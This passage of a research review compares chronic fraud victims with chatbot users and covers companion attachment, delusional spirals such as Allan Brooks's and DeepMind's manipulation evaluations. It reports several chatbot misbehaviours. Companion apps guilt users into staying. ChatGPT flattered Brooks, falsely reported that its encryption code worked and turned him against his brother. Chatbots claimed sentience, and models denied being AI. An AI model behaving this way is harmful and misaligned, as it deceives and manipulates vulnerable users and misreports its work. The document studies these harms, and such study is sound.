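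Some users reacted as if someone had died. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a person whose companion, "Rui", had existed only in GPT-4o. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had "cried all morning". These people could still talk to ChatGPT, so they were missing a particular character. Some users of the companion app Replika also felt intense loss after it changed, according to research summarised in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026).

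This is good evidence that strong attachment exists, but not of how common it is. People who didn't mind the change had little reason to post about it. Many of those who did post had other complaints, such as weaker reasoning. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 15% described experiences with the model, 11% concerned the campaign itself and 10% concerned users' rights and AI governance. The posts also don't show whether the writers felt better a month later, which matters because grief that passes is a harm of attachment but not lasting dependence.

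### Chatbots that discourage goodbyes

Some companion apps make it harder to leave even a single conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) used a language model to play a user saying goodbye to chatbots on six apps, and collected 200 replies from each app. It sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, including implying that the user was leaving too soon, implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and ignoring the goodbye.

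Five of the six apps used such tactics, and people in a separate test stayed engaged for longer after encountering them, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The tactics resemble those of romance fraudsters who make victims feel guilty for pulling away. But a few extra minutes of chat is a small effect, and guilt might prolong a conversation yet discourage the person from returning the next day.

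*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing online word games such as Wordle. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to the review. The participants had not sought out a companion, however, and people who do may respond differently.

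### When reliance helps

Some people may be better off relying on a chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people spent 15 minutes a day with an AI companion for a week, which reduced their loneliness. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites a study that identified "satisfied dependents", users who were less lonely than others but scored higher on problematic use. These users may benefit from chatbots while being attached to them.

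Results for longer use look less favourable. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship to less human contact and, through that, to lower wellbeing. Only 37% of the original 1,182 people responded at follow-up. The study also didn't assign people to use the service, so the link could arise because people whose friendships were already failing both turned to a companion and felt worse.

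It also matters whether the person has anyone else to turn to. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". The people in Zhao and colleagues' trial could often ask a friend or colleague instead. Someone without that option could lose their only listener if they lost the chatbot.

With skills, the value of reliance depends on how often the help is there. Suppose Rani and colleagues' figures are entirely the AI's doing, so that people gain 21.3 points when they have it and lose 15.3 when they don't. Relying on it improves their accuracy overall if they have it for more than this share of their judgements:

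Break-even share = loss without AI ÷ (loss without AI + gain with AI) = 15.3 ÷ (15.3 + 21.3) ≈ 42%

Anyone carrying a phone would easily pass that. The calculation assumes that the AI is right, though, and Rani and colleagues had removed the six news items it misjudged in testing. If an AI misled its users, the gain would become a loss, and people who had stopped checking for themselves would be less likely to notice.

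## Chat records of people who formed false beliefs with a chatbot

In the month-long trials, chatbots changed the average person only slightly, but chronic fraud victims are far from average. The closest parallel among chatbot users is someone who forms a false belief over days or months of conversation with a chatbot and keeps it when other people object. Inducing such a belief in a trial would be unethical, but chatbot software usually saves every message, so researchers and journalists have been able to trace how some of these beliefs developed.

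### Allan Brooks's three weeks

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter who lived near Toronto, had no history of mental illness. He had used ChatGPT for years, for recipes and advice during his divorce, and had come to trust it. On May 6, 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. Over the next three weeks he wrote about 90,000 words to it and received more than a million in reply, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times investigation that drew on his full chat history.

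Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He suggested that numbers might change over time, and ChatGPT called that revolutionary. Around midnight he asked whether he sounded delusional, and it replied, "Not even remotely crazy." When he said he hadn't finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either.

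Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. He also wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs to test the theory on encryption. When they made little progress, it reported success anyway, and Brooks, who had no training in computer science, couldn't tell that this was false. On May 15 he warned the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others that he could break the codes that protect the internet (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*). Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT told him this was because the findings were so serious, and added that a security agency was probably watching him.

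Brooks had sent screenshots to four old friends on the first day, and they were enthusiastic. His older brother, who visited later, was shocked and told him to snap out of it. Brooks told ChatGPT about this and said he was now playing the matter down. ChatGPT argued at length that the brother was mistaken and told Brooks, "You don't need him to believe you." Milton writes that by then Brooks trusted the chatbot more than he trusted his brother.

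Brooks also consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini, twice. The first time, his questions assumed that the theory worked, and Gemini compared him to Einstein. On May 24, after dozens of scientists had ignored his messages, he started a new chat and asked neutrally how likely such a theory was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was right close to zero. Brooks then passed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour. When ChatGPT finally conceded that none of it was real, he felt as if he had been scammed.

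When the reporters gave versions of Gemini and Claude excerpts of the conversation and asked them to continue it, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. Gemini therefore does not seem to have been more reliable than ChatGPT. It probably helped on May 24 because Brooks asked it a neutral question in a chat with no history. His doubts may have mattered too, since the scientists' silence had already shaken him.

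### How agreement could build a belief

Researchers have proposed a feedback loop that fits this sequence:

1. The user offers a vague idea, and the chatbot agrees with it and praises it.
2. The chatbot elaborates the idea with names, calculations and plans, which make it look better tested than it is.
3. The user commits to the idea by working on it, telling friends or writing to officials.
4. The user hears less correction, because they spend less time with other people and the chatbot helps to explain away objections.
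5. Each new reply builds on the conversation so far, so the chatbot tends to continue the story.

Other users describe a similar path. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said they had lost touch with reality while using chatbots. Many began with practical tasks, then moved on to emotional support or building large theories with the chatbot. Some publicised the work or pursued patents.

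Bayes' rule helps explain why 50 reality checks did Brooks so little good. It shows how reassurance can mislead a careful person, just as it earlier showed how a fraudster can make a warning ineffective in advance.

Suppose a man thinks his theory has a 1% chance of being right. He expects the chatbot to reassure him 90% of the time if the theory is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. Each reassurance then triples the odds he gives the theory (90 ÷ 30 = 3).

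| Reassurances so far | His estimate that the theory is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 6 | 88% |

If the chatbot reassures 90% of people whether they are right or wrong, its answers are not evidence either way, and he should still be at 1%. His arithmetic is correct, but he misjudged the chatbot and counted its six answers as six separate opinions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which a chatbot's bias towards agreement can lead even an ideal reasoner to a confident false belief. The model does not show that agreement was enough to cause a false belief in any real case.

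### Logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest detailed study of such conversations. The researchers collected logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some answered a public call, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion, so the study can't show how often chatbot use leads to delusion.

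The team read the logs and settled on 28 codes for things that users or chatbots did. A Gemini model then scored how well each code fitted each of the 391,562 messages, on a scale from 0 to 10, using the three preceding messages as context. For most codes, a score of seven or more counted as a match.

| Code | How often it applied |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
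| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

These rates are rough. People on the team checked 560 messages and agreed with the model on 78% of them. But among messages they checked because the model had flagged them, they rejected 86 of its 250 matches (about a third), so the true rates could be well below those in the table. Two of the 19 users account for 48% of all the messages, so the totals mostly describe a few very heavy users.

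The logs contain no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Chatbots also restate what users say and flatter them in ordinary conversations, so without that group we can't tell how unusual these rates are.

In one log, a user who had come to believe that AI was sentient brought the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances that suggested otherwise. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something others had tried to suppress. After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to turn romantic.

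Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people to examine who was influencing whom. In simplified form, their model is:

Log-odds that a message endorses a delusion = speaker's baseline + fading influence of the speaker's own earlier delusional messages + fading influence of the other side's

The statistical model predicted users' messages much better when it included the chatbot's influence on them. Users had a strong but very brief effect on chatbots. The largest average influence was the chatbot's on itself: its earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion again. The chatbot's influence on the user raised the user's odds of endorsing one by nearly half.

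If that is right, a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages does more to sustain a delusion than its tendency to echo the user. That would also help explain why starting a new chat worked for Brooks. But earlier messages can predict later ones without causing them. When a conversation turns to prophecy, both sides may produce more messages that look delusional, even if neither is persuading the other.

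The labels in both studies describe messages rather than beliefs. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence, and a coder who sees four messages can't check whether a belief meets that definition. Logs also leave out much of what happens outside the chat. Brooks's friends encouraged him by text message, and his brother's objection is in the log only because Brooks mentioned it.

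### A small share of many conversations

Samples of people who came to harm can't show how common the problem is. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for several kinds of risk, and the researchers then read summaries of groups of similar conversations.

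The most serious rating for what they call reality distortion potential covers conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusional belief or made up information. It applied to 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100, there were signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean:

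100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day

If each affected person had five such conversations a day, the daily total of 76,000 would come from about 15,000 people. But many more people could be affected over a year, if different people were affected at different times.

Even a good classifier can give a badly wrong estimate of how often something this rare happens. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. But if it wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported rate. Other errors lower the reported rate. The screening step missed roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations, and the chat records don't show when a user acts on a false belief without telling Claude.

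The summaries support parts of the proposed feedback loop. Claude distorted reality mostly by agreeing with users and seldom by inventing things. Users often built on its replies, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. Most users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended. But the researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether the belief lasted until the next day.

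Users may also reward this behaviour. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Training a chatbot to maximise such ratings could make the problem worse.

### Illness and distress before the chatbot

Some of these people may have developed delusions without a chatbot. Radio and television have long supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication, but after six weeks he had improved little and was spending most evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot may have undermined the treatment, or he may have turned to it because he was still ill.

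A chatbot can do harm even when illness or drugs come first. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Other cases have several possible causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested she had supernatural powers. She had exchanged thousands of messages with it over three months, but she arrived at hospital with a fever, confusion and total insomnia.

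For *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026), Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed the largest set of reports, 185 accounts that people had sent to the Human Line Project. Of these, 95 were about the writer and 90 were about someone else. Clinicians found signs of delusion in 55% of the accounts. Overall, 32% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but that figure is probably too low, because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about diagnoses. Among people who wrote about themselves, 55% mentioned an earlier diagnosis.

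Distressed or lonely people may also seek out chatbots. Companionship was the most common reason for use in these reports, at 20%. Social isolation appeared in 57%, but most reports don't establish whether it began before or after the chatbot use. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that prior vulnerability, heavy use and a chatbot's tendency to agree all contribute. This account is plausible but hard to test, since almost any case would fit it.

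Even with Brooks's full log available, experts disagreed about whether he had been psychotic. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan, who read hundreds of pages of it, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. A therapist he began seeing in July thought he was neither psychotic nor clinically delusional. He gave up his belief within an hour of seeing good evidence against it, which is unusual for a delusion in the psychiatric sense. The log shows that he was barely sleeping, but not whether the lack of sleep caused his belief or resulted from it.

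### Changes to the models

We can't observe what would have happened to Brooks in May without ChatGPT. Comparing cases before and after software changes is a weaker test, but a useful one because illness alone wouldn't explain why cases rise and fall with product updates. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it excessively flattering, and OpenAI also extended ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. In Morrin and colleagues' reports, most of the harm began between April and September of that year.

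That timing is suggestive, but only 86 reports gave a date. ChatGPT was also gaining users, and people filling in the form, which opened in August 2025, would have recalled recent events most easily. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, before Brooks asked about pi, so it can't directly explain his case, but the extended memory could have contributed.

Later models seem better, though not reliably so. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had research assistants grade conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5. One grader noted that GPT-4o had claimed to be conscious and asked the user to "stay with me". GPT-5 calmed some conversations down, but in one reply it both redirected the user and reinforced the delusion. For *DelusionEval* (2026), Moore, Mock and colleagues took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 real users and tested how current chatbots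 continued them. The chatbots still behaved in ways typical of delusional spirals. Continuing a conversation that has already gone wrong is a harder test than answering a fresh question.

Courts may eventually examine some of these questions. Brooks is suing OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight American state attorneys general filed separate suits against the company in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal campaign group, announced three more, which allege a death and harm to mental health. The claims in these suits are unproven allegations. In one reported case listed in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a court found that a user with a romantic chatbot was psychotic, but that finding concerns the user's illness rather than claims like these.

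### Recovery and return

Very little is known about how many people recover. Morrin and colleagues counted 8 reports of recovery and 30 of continuing symptoms, and the other 147 of the 185 had no clear outcome. More than 8 may have recovered, because the form for relatives and friends had no question about recovery and many people wrote while events were recent.

Brooks and Etienne Brisson, who runs the Human Line Project, say they have had the most success with people who have already begun to doubt, according to Futurism's *Reality Check*. This fits Brooks's own case, in which a brother's blunt objection failed but a neutral check succeeded after the theory had begun to look doubtful. They also say some people question their own experience after reading about others whose chatbots told them similar things. But people who already have doubts may be about to stop anyway, and the support group's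 work, like Project Sunbird's letters to fraud victims, has no control group.

Advice on breaking a chatbot habit comes mainly from users. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) analysed Reddit posts about compulsive use. In 18 of the 19 posts about replacing chatbots with activities such as writing, drawing or gaming, users said it helped. Deleting the app worked for some people and not for others. These posts are about time spent with chatbots, though, and a person who stops chatting can still hold a false belief.

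The reverse also happens. One user in Moore and colleagues' study told a chatbot that it was just an AI and might have lied, then added that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". An interviewee quoted in Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues' poster *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* kept using chatbots for a more practical reason, being "too productive with them".

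None of these studies followed people after they recovered, so there is no relapse rate to compare with how often fraud victims fall for another fraud. When a log stops, the user may have given up the belief, moved to another chatbot, or kept the belief and stopped talking about it.

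## What the fraud cases and the AI cases share, and where they differ

Researchers have studied fraud victims and chatbot users over different lengths of time, found them in different ways and measured different things. The table compares the eight bodies of evidence.

| Evidence | Length of contact | Who starts it | Intent to deceive | Outcome measured | How people entered the study | Persistence | Response to correction |
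|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail fraud records | Up to 18 years | Offender | Yes | Payments | They had paid at least once | 62% paid again, 9% more than 20 times | No record |
| Accounts of chronic victims | Months to years | Offender | Yes | Belief, as victims or relatives described it | The fraud had gone on despite warnings | Years in some cases | Often rejected relatives' warnings |
| Romance fraud interviews and messages | Weeks to more than a year | Offender | Yes | Tactics, isolation, payments | They came forward or police knew of them | Many returned to the same fraud or a new one | Dismissed friends, believed police for a time |
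| Warnings to people already paying | Often years of fraud, then one to five mailings | Offender, then officials | Yes, by the fraudster | Later payments | Officials had caught them sending money | 28.6% paid again within four months without a warning | 23.5% paid again after repeated warnings |
| AI persuasion trials with follow-ups | Usually one short chat | Researchers | Rarely | Attitudes, beliefs, donations | Mostly paid volunteers | From 14% after ten months to nearly all after two | Quick and large in the one trial that corrected a falsehood |
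| Week-long trust trial | 7 days | Researchers | Yes, about being human | Trust, one small favour | 22 volunteers from university networks | No later measurement | Most identified the AI, but nobody measured trust again |
| Month-long chatbot trials | 3 to 4 weeks | Researchers | No | Attachment, reliance, loneliness | Mostly paid volunteers | Attachment grew slightly during the month | No false belief to correct |
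| Chat records | Days to months | User | No sign of it | Delusional messages | They reported harm | Unknown after the logs end | Mixed |

In this table, the evidence of beliefs or payments lasting for years comes from people whom researchers found because they had already paid or been harmed. The trials that randomly assigned ordinary volunteers to groups gave them at most a month of contact. Comparing the two therefore cannot separate the effect of long contact from the differences between the worst affected people and everyone else.

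The corrections also reached people in different ways. In the trial where an AI promoted conspiracy theories, the rebuttal came from another AI chat minutes later. The mail fraud victims received their warnings by post, the same way the fraud had reached them. In a brief for NAPSA (2025), an American association for adult protective services, Langton and DeLiema suggest that warnings may work best when they use the same channel as the scam. If so, a daughter who objects in person may find it harder to change a parent's mind than the AI trials suggest.

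### The case for the comparison

In both the fraud and the AI cases, people can find a source hard to give up because they have a relationship with it. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) draws on research into human relationships to list three features they commonly share: each side's behaviour affects the other, nobody else could take the partner's place, and past exchanges shape later ones. Heavy use alone doesn't make a relationship. People in Britain spend almost five hours a day on their phones, but mostly treat the phone as a way of reaching other people.

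Romance offenders imitate all three features with daily messages, a character suited to the victim and a shared history. Kirk and colleagues wrote when most chatbots still started each conversation afresh, but they expected that longer memory and the ability to carry out tasks would make AI feel more like a partner. The users who mourned GPT-4o while they still had ChatGPT already saw one model as irreplaceable. Kirk and colleagues also argue that whether the AI feels anything in return hardly matters, because people respond to the relationship they perceive. Romance fraud supports this, since victims become attached to someone who doesn't exist.

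Trust in a source can also survive its mistakes. In the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues, the AI partner sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, and people accepted its apology for being forgetful. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

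People who can't spot false claims need some other way to learn that a source is unreliable. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI that had been wrong every time still persuaded 48% of people who hadn't seen the right answers, compared with 21% of those who had. Lottery fraud victims are usually like the people who hadn't seen the answers, because the caller keeps saying the prize is about to arrive and no single day proves the caller wrong.

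The evidence that AI reduces outside influence is weaker. Romance scammers discredit their victims' friends and relatives, and ChatGPT's replies did something similar to Allan Brooks's brother. But in the month-long trials, people spent about as much time with others as before, or slightly less. There was a clearer change in whom they wanted to ask for advice.

Harm could also be concentrated in a few people, as it was in the mail frauds. Suppose one chatbot user in 10,000 becomes 80 points more certain of a false belief and nobody else changes. The average rises by:

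80 ÷ 10,000 = 0.008 points

If AI persuasion severely harmed one person in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people would have about an 82% chance of including nobody who was affected. Yet Jones and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, and at that rate more than 70,000 of them would be harmed. The rate is invented, but it shows why a small average effect can't rule out severe harm to a minority.

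### The case against it

Fraudsters search for the people most likely to keep paying. One trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to learn a new contact's job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The scam team then decided whether to keep pursuing the contact.

This sifting could make it look as if the fraud had changed its victims even when it hadn't. Suppose workers contact 100,000 people and drop anyone who expresses doubts. 1% of these people never express any, and each of the others has a 50% chance of expressing them each week.

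| | Never express doubts | Sometimes express doubts | Share who never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| After ten weeks | 1,000 | about 97 | 91% |

Nobody in this example has become more trusting. A researcher who interviewed only the people left after ten weeks might still conclude that the fraudsters had destroyed their ability to doubt. Volunteers in AI trials have not been filtered in this way. Chatbot users do filter themselves, however, because people who dislike a chatbot's replies can stop using it. Records from the heaviest users may therefore exaggerate the chatbot's effect on them.

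A fraudster earns money only while the victim keeps paying, and so has a reason to answer doubts, invent emergencies and return under another name. A chatbot user who closes the app will usually hear much less from it. In the logs studied by Moore and colleagues, one person kept the relationship going by asking the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasting that message into new conversations.

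Fraud victims may also keep paying to recover what they have lost. Most chatbot users have no comparable sum at stake, although someone who has told friends and officials about a discovery has risked their reputation.

Cognitive decline explains some victims' behaviour. The Rush Memory and Aging Project followed more than 420 older people without dementia in the Chicago area and found that those whose cognition declined faster were more susceptible to scams.

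Cognitive decline probably can't explain most first payments. According to the National Institute of Justice, mail fraud victims with a known date of birth were 61 on average when they first paid. About 6.7% of people aged 60 to 64 have mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline that still allows them to live independently. Even if the rate were three times as high among victims of that age, about 80% of them would be unimpaired. The rate rises to about 25% at ages 80 to 84, so decline may be a larger part of why some people are still paying in their eighties.

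The measured effects of AI persuasion on political attitudes and donations mostly faded. But the participants in those studies heard nothing more from the AI, while mail fraud victims kept receiving letters. Nobody knows how quickly the victims' beliefs would have faded if the letters had stopped.

### The dispute over AI persuasion

Several researchers think the public and many experts overestimate AI's power to persuade. In *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that generative AI influenced the 2024 elections much less than many people had predicted. Voters already have loyalties, campaigns compete for scarce attention, and new information usually changes people's views only a little. They cite Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments, in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections.

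*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), by Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez, also predicts that fears about AI will exceed its actual effects. The paper expects that most people will still see little political news, and that AI will reinforce existing habits more than it changes them. It expects AI to matter more in other ways, such as making it cheaper for groups with few resources to produce content and monitor people.

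Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, accepts that chatbots can change people's minds in experiments, but notes that researchers paid the participants to talk to the chatbots and that elsewhere people can ignore messages they disagree with. Simon is more worried that careless use of AI by governments and news organisations will reduce trust in those institutions. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose AI out-argued elite debaters, partly agree, saying it would be hard to get people to spend 14 minutes in a conversation like theirs outside a paid survey.

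Simon and Altay also answer the objection that persuasion might build up through repetition. In an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, or about three a day, with minimal effect. Simon and Altay add that in laboratory studies, repeating a claim makes people more likely to believe it, but not if they distrust the source.

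This reply is stronger for advertising than for chatbots. An advertisement can't answer a viewer's objections, and viewers know that a campaign is trying to influence them. If repetition stops working because of distrust, an experiment with advertisements can't show what happens when someone has relied on a chatbot for years.

Kirk and colleagues raise a different problem, arguing that a long relationship with an AI can change a person's goals and their judgement of whether the AI is helping. Developers often treat those goals as fixed when they try to build an AI that serves them. Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for how an AI behaves within the psychological system it forms with the user. On this view, a user's satisfaction is incomplete evidence that the AI is good for them, because the relationship may have changed what satisfies them.

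The two arguments are compatible up to a point. An AI could fail to change an election result and still have a large effect on a few people's lives. The sceptics' evidence is mostly about averages among voters, whereas Kirk and colleagues ask what happens to one person over time. Jones and colleagues point out that single-session experiments would underestimate persuasion if trust grows with use, and overestimate it if people learn when to ignore the AI.

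### Whether immediate effects predict lasting ones

The trials with follow-ups provide strong evidence on single conversations. Changes in political attitudes mostly faded, so the sceptics are right that a large immediate effect can mostly disappear, but corrections of conspiracy beliefs barely faded. The size of the first effect was therefore a poor guide to how much would last.

Repeated contact can also change how people respond to a chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a four-week trial in which warm chatbots lost much of their early lead in appeal, while people's sadness at parting grew. People's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions. A developer who tested the chatbots only once would have overestimated their lasting appeal and missed most of the growth in attachment.

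That trial also changed a belief that participants could carry into other conversations. After four weeks, people who talked to warm versions scored 4.9 points higher than those who talked to cold ones on questions about whether AI really is conscious. In the single-session trial, the difference a month later was 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

This is strong evidence that the warm versions affected the belief, because the researchers assigned versions at random. It is weaker evidence that repetition made the difference, because they didn't randomly assign people to the two trials, and the single-session group had more time to forget.

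### Whether vulnerability comes from the person or the contact

The mail fraud records show that payments were concentrated in a small group, but they can't establish whether that group was vulnerable from the start.

Suppose 1,000 identical people each receive ten letters. Each person has a 5% chance of paying in response to each letter until their first payment, which raises the chance to 80% for every later letter. About 143 people will first pay in response to one of the first three letters. On average, this 14% will make 53% of all the payments, although they were no more vulnerable than anyone else at the start and paid early only by chance.

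Other fraud evidence suggests lasting differences in how susceptible people are to fraud. One man in Whitty's sample fell for more than 40 romance frauds, which is hard to explain by what any one offender did. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* reports only modest gaps between age groups, so age seems to be a much weaker marker of these differences.

The month-long trials are better evidence that contact can produce reliance in ordinary people. In the first week of the *Neural steering vectors* trial, people assigned to emotional topics scored 7.2 points higher on reliance than those assigned to policy, and by the fourth week the gap was 10.1 points. The reliance measure covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI and using its advice. Prior differences between people are unlikely to explain the gap's growth. The effect was modest, though, and people may have found an AI more useful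 for personal problems than for policy debates.

In the donation experiment, by contrast, people whom the AI had persuaded to give more were not detectably more generous months later. But one small donation is weak evidence about repeated payments in a relationship.

The chat records provide little evidence on this question because they include no similar heavy users who stayed well. The most plausible reading of all the evidence is that contact can make many people slightly more reliant, while differences between people help determine who is severely affected. No study has tested both factors together for long enough.

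### Whether a source must intend harm

One clear case of a well-meaning or indifferent source entrenching a false belief would show that intent isn't necessary. The chat records come close to providing one. Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and excessive agreement, in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. There is no sign that anyone wanted these users to adopt their particular beliefs. Companies may benefit when people keep chatting, but that is different from a fraudster's need to make someone believe in a prize.

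These records are moderately strong evidence that a false belief can grow without a deceiver, but weaker evidence that it can become entrenched without one. Illness or drugs may have sustained some of the beliefs, and Brooks gave his up within an hour of seeing good evidence against it.

Fraud provides some indirect support, because the messages that build trust can look innocent. Gressel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write several kinds of conversations, 250 of each, and ran them through three companies' content filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of the tax scams but only 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, which stopped before any request for money. The researchers considered those 2% false alarms.

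The filters mainly checked for abuse and open wrongdoing, so a purpose-built detector might do better. But if friendly attention wins a victim's trust, similar attention from a source with no plan to steal could win it too.

In the trials where an AI deceived people, the intent came from whoever gave it instructions. Gressel and colleagues told three models from 2024 and 2025 to play a human character, then asked each several times whether it was an AI. None admitted it. A company that meant no harm could therefore supply a chatbot that someone else uses for fraud.

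Intent may matter most once the person begins to doubt. A fraudster can invent a new explanation, change identity or bring in an accomplice to get the next payment. ChatGPT defended Brooks's theory for three weeks but conceded when he confronted it with Gemini's assessment, whereas a fraudster would have had good reason to keep arguing.

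## How to measure lasting belief change and dependence

AI developers already test whether their models can manipulate people, and some of these tests record what people do as well as what they think. But the tests that developers have described in detail usually end when the conversation does.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, whereas rational persuasion gives the person evidence to weigh.

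Participants first rated their view, from 0 to 100, on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group chatted with an AI that had a hidden goal and was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear or false urgency. The second group chatted with an AI that also had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The third group read arguments on flip cards and used no AI.

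Everyone then gave a second rating and had two chances to act on it. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and give part of their bonus to a charity the researchers had invented. In the other experiments, they could ask to speak to an adviser and spend bonus money on the fund or supplement they had chosen.

| Subject | Existing belief grew stronger | Switched sides | Petition or adviser | Money |
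|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI groups ahead of the cards | Both AI groups ahead | Both AI groups ahead | No clear difference |
| Finance | Both AI groups ahead, especially with manipulative instructions | Both AI groups ahead | No clear difference | Both AI groups ahead |
| Health | AI without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards | AI ahead only with manipulative instructions | No clear difference | No clear difference |

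Telling the AI to manipulate people raised the share of its replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3% in the policy chats, but usually made no clear difference to the outcome. People tended to change their minds less when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, which may be because it tried these appeals more often on people who were already resisting.

The flip cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows how much more persuasive the AI was than the cards, which is less than its full persuasion effect. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually convincing, and this may partly explain why the AI looked weakest on health.

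Each experiment took a single session and ended with a debriefing video and a quiz on it, so the results can't show whether any change lasted. Akbulut and colleagues suggest future tests in companionship and romance, the settings most like romance fraud.

### A threshold for dangerous persuasion

Google DeepMind uses this kind of experiment to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its list of potentially severe risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), updated in April 2026, keeps the threshold for this risk but still calls it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings over the course of its interactions with people, and if severe harm could reasonably result. This wording could cover months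 of contact, but it doesn't require the change to last.

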